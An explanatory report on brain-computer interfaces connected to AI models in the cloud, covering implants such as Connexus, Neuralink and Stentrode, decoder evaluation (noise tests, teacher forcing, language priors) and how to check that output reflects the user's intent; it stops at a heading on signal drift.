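# Connecting the human brain to AI in the cloud: risks of AI systems that act on neural data, and their oversight

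## How a brain is connected to AI in the cloud

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech, and sometimes also stimulates the brain. Most people with an implanted BCI are paralysed or have lost clear speech, and they use it to move a cursor, type or talk. Scientists first used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, in 1924, and the term "brain-computer interface" dates from 1973, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019). Much more recently, AI programs have taken over interpreting the brain signals, and a few systems pass the result to a general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots. These models normally run in the cloud, on remote servers reached over the internet.

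Neural data (recordings of activity in the nervous system, and whatever a program computes from them) pass through several devices, and often several companies, before the system acts on them. A wrong word or click can originate at any of those points, and the errors look much alike from the outside, so anyone judging whether such a system is safe first needs to know the route the data take.

### One signal, from electrode to action

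In June 2026, surgeons at University of Michigan Health implanted the first long-term Connexus, a BCI from Paradromics (2026). The patient, a 68-year-old woman, has primary lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and people outside her family struggle to understand her speech. When she tries to make a "p" sound, neurons in her motor cortex (the part of the brain that controls the muscles) still fire, but her mouth cannot make the movement.

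More than 400 electrodes pick up that firing, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants*. A thin wire under the skin carries the signals down her neck to a transceiver in her chest, which sends them by radio to a receiver on a nearby computer. The computer runs the decoder, a program that estimates from neural data what a person intends, says, perceives or feels. Here the decoder identifies phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and then assembles words and sentences. The computer shows the sentence or speaks it aloud, and the woman can carry on or try again. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that she had chosen her own words this way and talked to her grandchildren in a live phone call. The company quoted two of her utterances that came out without a mistake. They show that the system can work, but they don't establish an error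 rate.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, describes the decoding step in an earlier speech system, which Willett and colleagues published in 2023. The system recorded 192 channels from inside the cortex and counted the spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) on each channel in steps of 50 milliseconds, which gave 192 numbers per step. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps, converted these numbers into a score for each possible phoneme. A language model then used the scores to choose a likely sentence. The system produced 62 words a minute, with a word error rate of 23.8 per cent, or nearly one error for every four words. The language model's choice also depends on its language prior, which is its expectation of which words are likely before it considers any neural data.

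In a trial called VOICE, Elon Musk's implant company Neuralink connected one participant's implant to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer, as CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reported. A decoder turns brain signals into an instruction for the agent, which works out the steps. Instead of controlling a cursor and making each click, the user makes a request and watches the agent carry it out with clicks it chooses itself. CHIP Polska notes that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on the system's speed, accuracy or reliability.

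The participant used to start and stop speech decoding with a physical button. A new program, introduced at the same visit, detects from his brain activity when he wants to speak and starts decoding automatically. The case for this feature is strong because people with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) gradually lose control of their muscles and may eventually be unable to press any button. But it also makes turning decoding on and off depend on another estimate from brain activity, and errors in that estimate matter for safety.

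### What each sensor records

A decoder can only recover information that its sensor picks up, and sensors differ enormously. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex, such as those in Connexus and Neuralink's implant, sit close enough to neurons to detect individual spikes. However, they cover only small patches of tissue, with several hundred or a thousand contacts in a brain of about 86 billion neurons.

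Electrodes on the brain's surface, or on the membrane above it, record the summed activity of the many neurons underneath. That is enough for some tasks, such as opening and closing a robotic glove, which requires far less information than producing a sentence. NEO, a coin-sized implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle Technology, drives such a glove when it detects a paralysed patient's attempt to move a hand, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

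Synchron, a New York company, implants its device without opening the skull. The device, called the Stentrode, is a mesh tube that doctors thread through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel over the brain's motor area (Infobae, *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral*, 2026). Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) gives the signal's average bandwidth as 233 hertz, stable over 12 months. A neuron's spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, too brief for a signal of that bandwidth to capture, so the Stentrode records the rhythms of whole populations of neurons. Huxiu concludes that using better AI to process the signal can hardly make up for recording it through a vessel wall. That seems right, at least for tasks that depend on fine detail.

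The skull and scalp further blur electrical signals recorded outside the head. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe consumer EEG headsets as giving only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, with readings that muscle movements and outside noise easily disrupt. Brain scanners do better in some respects. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag seconds behind the activity of neurons. A decoder that Tang and colleagues trained on hours of fMRI scans produces paraphrases of the words a person has in mind, not a transcript. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is much faster because it picks up the brain's magnetic fields. *text without typing* describes Brain2Qwerty v2, a system that researchers at Meta and several European institutions developed using MEG. Nine people typed sentences for a total of 90 hours. An encoder split their brain activity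 into characters, a second model converted the characters into representations of words, and a language model corrected the result. Because the participants were physically typing, the recordings contained commands to their fingers. Both fMRI and MEG scanners are also large hospital machines that people cannot wear.

An implant's access to thoughts depends on its position in the brain as well as its resolution. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that a decoder in motor cortex only intercepts commands on their way to the muscles and does not reach private thoughts. However, Paradromics reports that its Connexus implant recorded distinct patterns for speech that its participant attempted and speech that she only imagined, so recordings from a speech implant contain at least some inner language. A decoder in that position still cannot read arbitrary thoughts, but it may well have access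 to more than the user means to say.

### Reading, acting and stimulating

The possible harm depends heavily on how the decoder's output is used. Some systems only interpret neural data. For example, a program that flags epilepsy in an EEG recording or scores a night's sleep gives an estimate to a person who can check it against other evidence. Other systems use the output to move a cursor or a robotic arm, speak into a phone call, or instruct an agent. If one of these systems makes a mistake, the user may not notice until after a message has been sent.

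Systems that stimulate the brain change it. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease measures a rhythm deep in the brain and adjusts electrical pulses in response. This is a closed loop, a system that measures brain activity, acts on the person, and measures again to choose its next action. An error in a closed loop alters the signal the system measures next. Some closed loops work without surgery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to two consumer sleep products, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor EEG and respond with sound.

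These categories describe how a system is used, so the same hardware can move between them. In June 2026 the German company CorTec reported that a stroke patient had controlled a computer by thought through an implant that also stimulated the brain to help recovery of movement. Its chief executive said he knew of no earlier case of one implant doing both (Alexander, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*). A safety review that assesses the hardware only once and classifies it as "reading" or "stimulating" would miss a later change in use.

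### What runs on the body and what runs in the cloud

Simple arithmetic explains why the implant has to do some of the processing. Take an illustrative implant with 1,024 channels that samples each one 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample:

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 ≈ 2 × 10⁸ bits per second.

Bluetooth carries a few million bits per second at best. Neuralink's N1 chip therefore detects spikes itself and sends only those, in small digital packets, to a phone or computer that decodes them, according to the investment firm Social Capital. If the illustrative implant sent only a 4-bit spike count per channel every 50 milliseconds, its stream would shrink 2,500-fold, to about 82,000 bits per second. But the rest of the signal is lost, so no later program can use it and no investigator can examine it after an accident.

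In both the Neuralink and the Paradromics designs, the decoder runs near the user. Companies use the cloud earlier, to train decoders on stored recordings, and the system uses it later, to send text or a command to a large general model. Delay is a large part of the reason for decoding near the user. Martins and colleagues put the round trip between New York and London at about 90 milliseconds, using a 2014 figure. The adaptive stimulators in *Superintelligence, Superintimate* make each decision in under 10 milliseconds, so a reply from a transatlantic server would arrive nine decisions too late, and even a server in the same city would leave little margin. A cursor that moves dozens of times a second would lag by several updates, and its user would keep overshooting. In speech, 90 milliseconds is less than two of the decoder's 50-millisecond steps, which is short enough for conversation,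 and the delay hardly matters for an agent that books a taxi.

The effect of a lost connection depends on which link fails. If the link between implant and phone fails, everything stops, and a user who cannot speak may lose the only means of telling anyone. If the internet fails but the local link holds, the decoder can keep producing text and cursor movements without the remote model. However, an agent that has already received its instruction can keep working on a server while its user has no way to reach it. A stimulator that relied on a remote program would have to hold its last setting or switch to a fixed one, and its designers would have to decide which in advance. These effects are inferred from how the system is connected rather than drawn from recorded accidents.

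Some of the industry is moving more computation towards the body. Paradromics announced in November 2026 that it would use Nvidia's Holoscan platform and edge computing (processing close to the sensor) in its development work, Huxiu reports. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes a similar legal requirement, under which decoding would happen on the implant or a hub beside it and only finished commands would leave the device. This would keep raw recordings off the network, but it would not stop an agent in the cloud from misinterpreting a finished command.

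### The brain/cloud interface proposal

Martins and colleagues proposed a far denser connection, a "brain/cloud interface" in which a brain and remote computers would exchange signals continuously. It depends on robots small enough to enter cells. Three types would travel through the blood vessels, cross the barrier that protects the brain, and steer themselves into place. "Endoneurobots" would sit where each neuron generates its electrical spikes, "gliabots" inside the brain's supporting cells, and "synaptobots" beside the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Together they would transmit up to about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second to a supercomputer in the cloud through a 30-cubic-centimetre network of nanorobotic optical fibres.

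That rate is meant to cover everything the brain's synapses process. Martins and colleagues estimate that the brain has about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which together handle about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. That is about 18 spikes per second for each synapse and 13 bits for each spike. The design sends all of this data to the computers, which then select what to use.

The proposal would require about 300 million times the illustrative implant's 2 × 10⁸ bits per second, enough to fill 27 million one-terabyte drives in an hour. By contrast, very little of what present devices record becomes a command. Neuralink's record for cursor control is 11.32 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

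In 2019, Martins and colleagues thought it conceivable that a link between the brain and the cloud would arrive within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. Their paper was published as "hypothesis and theory", and the proposal depends on steps nobody has taken, such as building a factory that can mass-produce the tiny robots it requires. It also assumes that millions of these robots could settle in a brain without disrupting it, which a safety reviewer would want to see demonstrated first. Martins and colleagues expect the link to give people instant access to human knowledge and direct contact with AI systems, and some advocates of merging brains with AI hope it would also make advanced AI less dangerous. The proposed hardware has little bearing on devices now in use, but the data path from neurons to AI on distant servers already exists in a very limited form.

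### Brain foundation models

Until recently, engineers built each decoder for one person and one task. The user imagines moving a hand or squeezing a fist, and the software records which neural activity goes with which instruction. After about 20 minutes (Social Capital's figure for Neuralink), the software can move a cursor. A brain foundation model, by contrast, is a large model that developers train on many people's neural data and then adapt to particular users and tasks.

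The usual training method needs no labels. The program hides part of a recording, the model predicts the hidden part from the rest, and training adjusts the model to reduce the error. Repeated over thousands of hours of recordings, this teaches the model regularities in brain signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several examples, including BrainLM, trained on 6,700 hours of fMRI, BrainWave, trained on more than 40,000 hours of EEG recorded on the scalp and inside the skull, and NeuroLM, which converts EEG into tokens, the units a language model works with, so that one model can handle both EEG and text. To apply a trained model to a specific task, developers add a small set of labelled examples, or sometimes none.

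In the guessing game, the model learns whatever helps it fill the gap, which may include muscle noise or the quirks of one hospital's equipment. Information about what a person intends comes only from the labelled examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that such models may perform poorly for groups under-represented in the training data. China's medical regulator has taken up the data problem by approving a standard for how makers of AI-based BCIs collect, annotate and store brain recordings, according to Global Times' *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*. The standard takes effect in September 2027.

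On 2 October 2026, Neuralink announced a foundation model built on more than 50,000 hours of implant use, in a post reproduced by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). Many of those recordings had no detailed human labels and had long gone unused, as Łysoń notes in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The model counters signal drift, the change over time in how recorded signals relate to what the person intends. Decoders built on it work for weeks, whereas earlier ones lasted days, and some users now spend ten minutes a week on calibration instead of ten minutes a day. However, Neuralink lists pooling data across participants as a future direction, which suggests that the current model learns mostly from each person separately. If so, it is only partly a brain foundation model.

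Synchron announced a model, Chiral, in March 2025 and called it the first of its kind. In December 2026, Huxiu still described Chiral as an item on the company's roadmap.

### Devices in late 2026

Few people have these implants. A 2024 survey by Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found 67 volunteers in BCI trials between 1998 and the end of 2023, and the researcher Mariska Vansteensel's updated estimate is roughly 150, according to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. Adding up published results would be a poor way to check that number because, as Tu (2026) found in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, study groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu declines to call any type of implant generally safe.

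Neuralink accounts for much of the growth. It had 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in late January 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, and more than 30 by November. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the large study that comes before an application to sell a device. Permission for the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Blindsight, Neuralink's stimulating implant for blind people, has not yet been implanted in anyone, according to Clubic.

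China is ahead on approvals. Its regulator cleared the NEO implant for sale on 13 March 2026, after tests on 32 patients. That July, a patient in Shanghai who had been paralysed in a car crash ten years earlier received the first commercial implant.

Ten people received Synchron's first-generation device. In November 2026 the company paused recruitment for trials of the second generation because of a performance problem in the lead that carries signals from the Stentrode to the implanted electronics. It reported no safety problem, and the FDA had not ordered the pause. In 2024, several of Neuralink's electrode threads slipped out of the brain of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks of surgery. He lost control of the cursor until engineers rewrote the decoding software, which restored performance even though the sensor stayed damaged.

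Consumer devices don't require surgery. Besides the sleep headbands, Emotiv has sold earbuds with EEG sensors, and Neurable and the audio company Master & Dynamic released EEG headphones in 2024. Meta's wristband, which is often grouped with these devices, measures electrical activity in the forearm muscles and records nothing from the brain.

Brain implants are still rarely paired with a general AI model. Neuralink has tried Grok with one participant in its VOICE trial, and Synchron has used OpenAI's models to extend what its users can do. These few cases give little evidence about whether such pairings are safe, but the chain from brain to cloud is clear enough to show where each kind of failure would begin.

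| Point in the chain | What can go wrong | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and lead | Electrodes shift, or a lead performs poorly | The decoder works from a weaker signal |
| Implant's chip | It discards activity that matters | No later step can recover the loss |
| Wireless link | It drops out, lags or lets an intruder in | The user loses control, or someone else gains it |
| Start-and-stop detection | It mistakes other activity for a wish to speak | Unintended words come out |
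| Decoder | Signal drift sets in, or the language prior outweighs the neural data | The output is wrong, and may still read fluently |
| Remote server | It responds late, goes offline or leaks neural data | The AI's help stops, or private data escape |
| AI agent | It misjudges the user's goal | It takes steps the user never wanted |
| Stimulator | It delivers the wrong pulse or the wrong timing | The brain changes, and so does the next measurement |
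| Feedback to the user | It comes too late or hides the error | The user cannot correct the mistake in time |

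## Testing whether the output comes from the brain

A speech decoder weighs two things: how well each candidate sentence fits the recording, and how likely that sentence was before anyone recorded anything. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(text | signal) ∝ p(signal | text) × p(text)

The left side is the probability of a text given the signal. On the right, p(signal | text) is the neural evidence, meaning how probable this recording would be if the person had meant that text. The other term, p(text), is the language prior. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The decoder multiplies the two terms on the right for each candidate text, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

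Suppose a user tries to say "I can't take these pills" (sentence B), and the decoder's other candidate is "I can take these pills" (sentence A). The prior probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the recording fits B twice as well as A. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for B, so B's probability is 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.18. The screen shows A, the opposite of what the user meant, even though the recording fits B better. If the recording fits B 20 times as well, the products are 0.9 and 2.0, and B's probability rises to 0.69. The two sentences are equally probable when the recording fits B nine times as well. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less a message resembles what people usually say, the clearer the recording has to be to keep the system from replacing it with a more common one. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey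 of the field, singles out names, negation and unusual expressions as the cases where a decoder needs to keep an unlikely choice open.

If the signal carries no information, perhaps because a lead has failed, the recording fits both sentences equally well and the output depends only on the prior. The decoder still prints "I can take these pills" with a probability of 0.9. Fluent output proves nothing about the signal, because the language model produces fluent text whether or not the electrodes are picking anything up.

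### The noise test

An obvious check is to feed the decoder random noise and see whether its score drops. Researchers who turned EEG into text mostly skipped this check until Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran it in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* They used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-movement recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For each word a reader's eyes rested on, the decoder received 840 numbers describing the EEG at that moment, and a pretrained language model turned the sequence into a sentence.

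Jo and colleagues trained and tested each model in four ways: with EEG for both, with noise for both, with EEG for training and noise for testing, and the reverse. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of its words that also occur in the correct text. With the language model BART, the score was 13.69 when EEG was used for both and 14.22 when noise was used for both, and the two mixed set-ups scored in between. Across three language models and two selections of the data, EEG scored higher than noise in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three.

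The generated sentences are even stronger evidence. When a person read a film review that called its subject neither particularly good nor monstrous, the model produced this sentence from their EEG: "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." From noise, it produced a sentence about a man who studied at the University of Virginia. Both read like the opening of a Wikipedia biography, which is what a model trained partly on Wikipedia would write if its input gave it no useful information.

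Earlier papers had reported scores of around 40, and the difference came from a practice called teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. Under teacher forcing, the test program replaces the model's own earlier words with the correct ones. If the model starts with "He was" when the sentence begins "The film is", the program supplies "The film is" and the model only has to predict the next word. This is a sensible way to train a model, but in a test it gives away most of the answer. Nobody can do the same for a BCI user, because only the user knows the correct words. Teacher forcing roughly tripled BART's scores, whether the input was EEG (39.31) or noise (39.69).

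The criticism came partly from inside the field, since one co-author, Yiqun Duan, had been first author of DeWave, an EEG-to-text system whose published results relied on teacher forcing.

### The COFETT study

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (July 2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues repeated the noise test on eight models and offered a new dataset, COFETT, as a fairer trial of EEG. With teacher forcing, DeWave scored 41.25 on ZuCo when given EEG and 41.62 when given noise. Without teacher forcing, it scored 14.36 and 14.42 respectively. No model showed a statistically significant difference between its EEG and noise scores.

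| Model | ZuCo with teacher forcing (BLEU-1), EEG / noise | ZuCo without it (BLEU-1), EEG / noise | COFETT (correlation × 100), EEG / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBART | 39.12 / 39.50 | 13.75 / 14.18 | 14.92 / 5.96 |
| BELT | 42.04 / 42.16 | 15.55 / 15.52 | 16.72 / 6.40 |
| DeWave | 41.25 / 41.62 | 14.36 / 14.42 | 15.21 / 5.92 |
| T5 | 43.33 / 43.60 | 16.59 / 15.50 | 16.88 / 6.31 |
| EEGPT | 43.00 / 43.34 | 16.34 / 16.04 | 17.13 / 6.51 |

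Zhang and colleagues blame ZuCo as much as the models. EEG changes from day to day even when the same person imagines the same sentence, and ZuCo contains no repeated readings from which a model could learn what stays constant. For COFETT, two people wore a 128-electrode cap in four sessions a day over eight days, with more than 250 trials per session. In each trial they read a short everyday Chinese sentence word by word, then silently recalled it. They went through one set of sentences four times and another set sixteen times.

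The scoring changed too. The test converts the EEG into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a meaning) and measures how closely it correlates with the embedding of the correct sentence, instead of scoring decoded words. It uses no teacher forcing, and the training and test recordings come from different sessions. EEG scores clearly higher than noise on this measure (last column of the table), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that decoding text from EEG is feasible.

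The evidence supports a much smaller claim. The best correlation, 0.17, accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. Two recordings made close together in time from the same person were 21.7 per cent similar if the sentence was the same and 21.5 per cent similar if it was different. Similarity was more than three percentage points lower when the recordings came from different days, so the date mattered far more than the sentence. Recordings from two different people were slightly less alike when the sentence was the same than when it was different. The researchers roughly project that matching the quality of machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of every sentence, or 40 times the present data, assuming the gains don't diminish.

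The comparison also has problems. For all eight models, the noise score on COFETT matches the noise score on ZuCo to two decimal places. The two datasets contain different sentences in different languages, so the researchers seem to have reused one baseline instead of running the noise test on the new data. The tests also used sentences that appeared in training, and adding training sentences from outside the test set brought no further gain. When the researchers went back to scoring generated words, EEG's advantage over noise disappeared even with the repetitions: EEGPT had a BLEU-1 of 16.23 with EEG and 16.04 with noise. The researchers also chose the participants from seven volunteers for their scores on an attention test, which makes them a favourable sample. COFETT gives reasonable grounds for thinking that EEG contains a trace of language, but not for trusting a headset that prints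 sentences.

### Newer EEG models

Developers have responded to the noise test with mixed results. A 2025 model called GLIM dropped teacher forcing, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, found that it still wrote fluent "He was..." sentences from pure noise. They also showed that BLEU can mislead. An older model that printed the same sentence for every input got the highest BLEU-1 score of the three they compared, 11.90, against 8.98 for their own system, SemKey, and 7.84 for GLIM. They then tested whether the output could be matched to the right sentence out of 24, where guessing succeeds 4.17 per cent of the time. The older model scored 4.17 per cent, GLIM 10.74 per cent and SemKey 16.24 per cent.

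SemKey first estimates a few broad properties from the EEG, such as topic and sentiment, and then makes the language model use the EEG for every word. It produces gibberish when given noise, which is a safety advantage because the user or a carer can see that something has gone wrong. But even with real EEG, it recovers fewer than 3 in 100 of the meaningful words. Its topic detector is right 84 per cent of the time, but it only has to distinguish film reviews from Wikipedia text. People read the two kinds of text in separate tasks, so the detector may be picking up differences between the recordings that are unrelated to meaning.

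In *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), a decoder extracts a few keywords from the EEG, and a language model builds a sentence around them with help from a collection of sentences suited to the task. Keywords from the EEG gave better results than random ones, and the paper concludes that the language prior alone cannot explain its gains. But this comparison is lenient, because a trained decoder fed pure noise would probably still guess common keywords, which would beat random ones. Running the same trained decoder on noise would be a better test.

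A decoder that relies on a strong language model can still depend on brain data. Yang and colleagues describe a control experiment on one such decoder, the fMRI decoder of Tang and colleagues. When the researchers replaced the scores derived from the brain with random ones, performance fell to chance. When they erased the preceding text instead, performance dipped and then recovered. The decoder therefore needed the brain recordings throughout, unlike the models that Jo and colleagues tested on ZuCo.

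### How implanted speech systems compare

Implanted systems hardly need a noise test. In the standard trial, a sentence appears on a screen and the participant tries to say it. A language model alone has practically no chance of guessing the sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. If the decoder gets almost every word right, and the sentence was not in its training data, the information must have come through the electrodes.

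The best evidence comes from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. In 2024, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported 99.6 per cent word accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on his first day. On the second day the vocabulary grew to 125,000 words and accuracy fell to 90.2 per cent, then rose to 97.5 per cent with more training. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly two years of his use at home. With an improved decoder and the same 125,000-word vocabulary, he copied sentences at about 31 words a minute with more than 99 per cent accuracy when he voiced the words. When he mouthed them silently, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy.

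Other groups compete to decode stored recordings of attempted speech. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) reports word error rates of 6.19 and 1.62 per cent on two public benchmarks, using a compact decoder and a small language model. The 2023 system of Willett and colleagues had an error rate of 23.8 per cent.

The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) lists error rates before and after the language model is applied, which help to estimate how much the model contributes. The 2023 system got 19.7 per cent of phonemes wrong before the language model was applied and 23.8 per cent of words wrong afterwards. If the phoneme errors fell at random, a four-phoneme word would be entirely correct only 0.803⁴ = 42 per cent of the time, so 58 per cent of such words would contain a mistake. By this estimate,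 the language model removed more than half of the word errors, but it started from a mostly correct string of phonemes.

In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) used no external language model. Their decoder, trained on implant recordings from a participant with ALS, got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong, most often by misplacing the gaps between words. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence, and a character error rate usually means a much higher word error rate. Even this decoder has a prior, since a network trained on English sentences learns some English.

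Two systems tested with Harrell allow a direct comparison within one person. One turned his brain activity straight into a synthetic voice, and listeners who wrote down what they heard got a median of 43.75 per cent of the words wrong, according to He and colleagues. The other, a text decoder, had an error rate of 2.5 per cent when he copied sentences. The language model doesn't account for the whole gap, because the voice system had to produce sound within hundredths of a second and couldn't go back to revise. Still, the 2.5 per cent figure overstates how well the electrodes read speech.

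### What happens outside the copying task

At home, the screen shows no target sentence, so only the user knows what he meant to say. Harrell rated his own output and counted even "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3 per cent were completely right, he corrected another 12.9 per cent, he rated 26.1 per cent mostly correct, and the rest were wrong.

That is far below 99 per cent, partly because it counts whole sentences rather than single words. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word has a 99 per cent chance of being right, all 11 will be right about 90 per cent of the time. With silent speech, which he came to prefer because it tired him less, he reached 96.5 per cent per word, which gives about 68 per cent for a whole sentence. Fatigue, long utterances and the use of an older decoder for most of the period probably explain much of the remaining difference.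 Nature Asia (2026) lists accuracy in natural conversation among the things that still need work, and notes that the study had a single participant.

This decoder can make mistakes and still produce sentences that make sense. One sentence that Harrell marked as only mostly correct reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The odd content might make a listener suspicious, but the grammar is correct, and a wrong date or dose would be even harder to notice.

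In answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), Harrell says that the decoder works much better with more context and does worst on sentences of about three words or fewer. He suspects that most of his completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Both remarks fit the formula, because a short sentence gives the language model little context for settling an uncertain sound, and an exact, uncommon word starts with a low prior probability.

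Software changes have increased the system's influence over Harrell's sentences in some ways and reduced it in others. About a year after surgery, the team began feeding his recent sentences into the language model so that it could choose the wording that best suited the conversation. That should help with ordinary talk but make it harder to change the subject suddenly. The team later added a filter for bad language, and an assessor should ask whether the user can switch such a filter off. Over the same period, Harrell has gained more freedom to correct the output. At first he could only pick from the decoder's five most likely sentences, which was no help if his message wasn't among them. Later he could replace single words, then insert and delete them, and finally use a full on-screen keyboard to enter text that the speech decoder handles badly, such as web addresses.

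### When a chatbot writes the reply

A language model that chooses between "can" and "can't" is still used to recover the user's sentence, but when a chatbot drafts a reply, there may be no sentence in the user's head to recover. The best-documented case is Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, who has ALS, cannot speak, and types by moving a cursor with his implant. Tangermann reported in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith used Grok in 2025 to draft his responses on the social network X. Smith was open about this, saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

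His reason was speed. Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI* reports that Grok helps him keep up with conversation and even suggests witty replies. Someone who picks out letters with a cursor often finishes a sentence after the conversation has moved on, too late for a joke to work. Harrell's experience supports the general point that speed matters. He has kept a full-time job, sends twenty to thirty short messages a day and joins a few calls every working day. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he recalls his elation when the speech decoder worked in the first session, but adds that it solved only half of the problem, because he also needed a computer mouse to work independently.

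Harrell and Smith have accepted different trade-offs. Harrell's system in 2026 offers replacement words that suit the context, but he composes the sentence himself and tolerates sometimes not getting the word he wants. Smith gets his reply out in time by accepting wording he didn't compose. In Neuralink's VOICE trial, the user's words are instructions to Grok rather than the message itself.

Suggested replies make drafting faster by reducing how much of the message has to come from the user's brain. Choosing one of four replies conveys two bits of information from the user, however long the reply is, and the chatbot supplies the rest.

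When a chatbot drafts a message and a person approves it, it can be unclear whose statement it is. He and colleagues raise the same issue, as a question of "who said what", for speech decoders that use language models. Smith says that his approval makes the words his, and for most purposes that seems right. People sign letters that their assistants wrote, and the letters are still taken as their own. But approval only means something if refusing is easy. If accepting a draft takes one click and replacing it takes a minute of slow typing, many people will accept a draft that is only close to what they meant. Their friends may then form an impression of them that comes partly from the chatbot, with no tone of voice or facial expression to correct it.

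Whether the output comes from the user's brain hardly matters for a post on X. But for consent to treatment, a will or testimony, a drafted reply shouldn't count as the person's own statement unless they have confirmed its substance separately, for example by answering the same question worded in two opposite ways. It would also help if the device recorded which words the user composed, which the decoder changed and which a chatbot proposed, along with how often the user edits or rejects a draft, since a user who accepts every draft may not really be choosing.

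### Tests an assessor should demand

The developer should run the complete system on noise of the same length and timing as real recordings, and should also train a second copy on noise from the beginning, as Jo and colleagues did. If the score holds up on noise, the system doesn't need brain signals. A collapse in the score is weaker evidence that it does, because the noise may look unlike anything in the decoder's training data, as Yang and colleagues point out. Training the second copy on noise deals with much of that objection. The developer can also pair real recordings with the wrong sentences, which keeps everything about the signal except its link to the text. The assessor should look at the output as well as the score, because a device that prints nothing, or obvious nonsense, is safer than one that prints a plausible sentence. The test should also include periods of rest, because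 Harrell's system occasionally produced nonsensical text when he was apparently asleep.

The next test is to remove the language model and report the errors that remain, in phonemes or characters. An equally useful test is to keep the language model but replace the neural scores with random ones, which shows how well the prior performs alone. Together, the two results show how much each part contributes. Average scores will still hide the failure in the pills example, so the test set should include pairs of sentences that differ only in a name, a number or a "not", with the less likely version as the right answer about half the time.

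The developer must check that the test sentences are new to the system. Testing on a participant left out of training isn't enough if everyone read the same text. Even good implant studies differ in whether their test sentences are new. In a 2025 streaming speech system that He and colleagues review, the sentences in the general test had appeared in training almost seven times each on average. A 2020 system reached an error rate of about 3 per cent for its best participant, but only on a closed set of 50 sentences that it had also been trained on. Such results can be honest, but they are weak evidence of how well a system would decode a sentence the user has just thought up. For a device meant for conversation, the developer should test spontaneous speech as well as copying, as Card and colleagues did, and report the two results separately.

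The last check is the user's own confirmation, which must work in daily life as well as in the laboratory. An assessor should find out whether the user sees the text before anyone else does, how long a correction takes, and how often it succeeds. Harrell estimates that when he opens the correction screen, he gets the sentence completely right 30 to 40 per cent of the time. He also switches off the rating step a few times a week, sometimes because his chair is too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. A wrong sentence could do the most harm at those times, so the assessor should also test the device without that step.

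## Keeping decoding accurate as brain signals change

A decoder can pass all of those tests and still fail a month later. Its settings are based on how a person's brain activity related to their intentions when engineers last fitted it, and signal drift gradually makes those settings wrong. The usual remedy is recalibration, or refitting the decoder to newer recordings.

### Why a working decoder stops working

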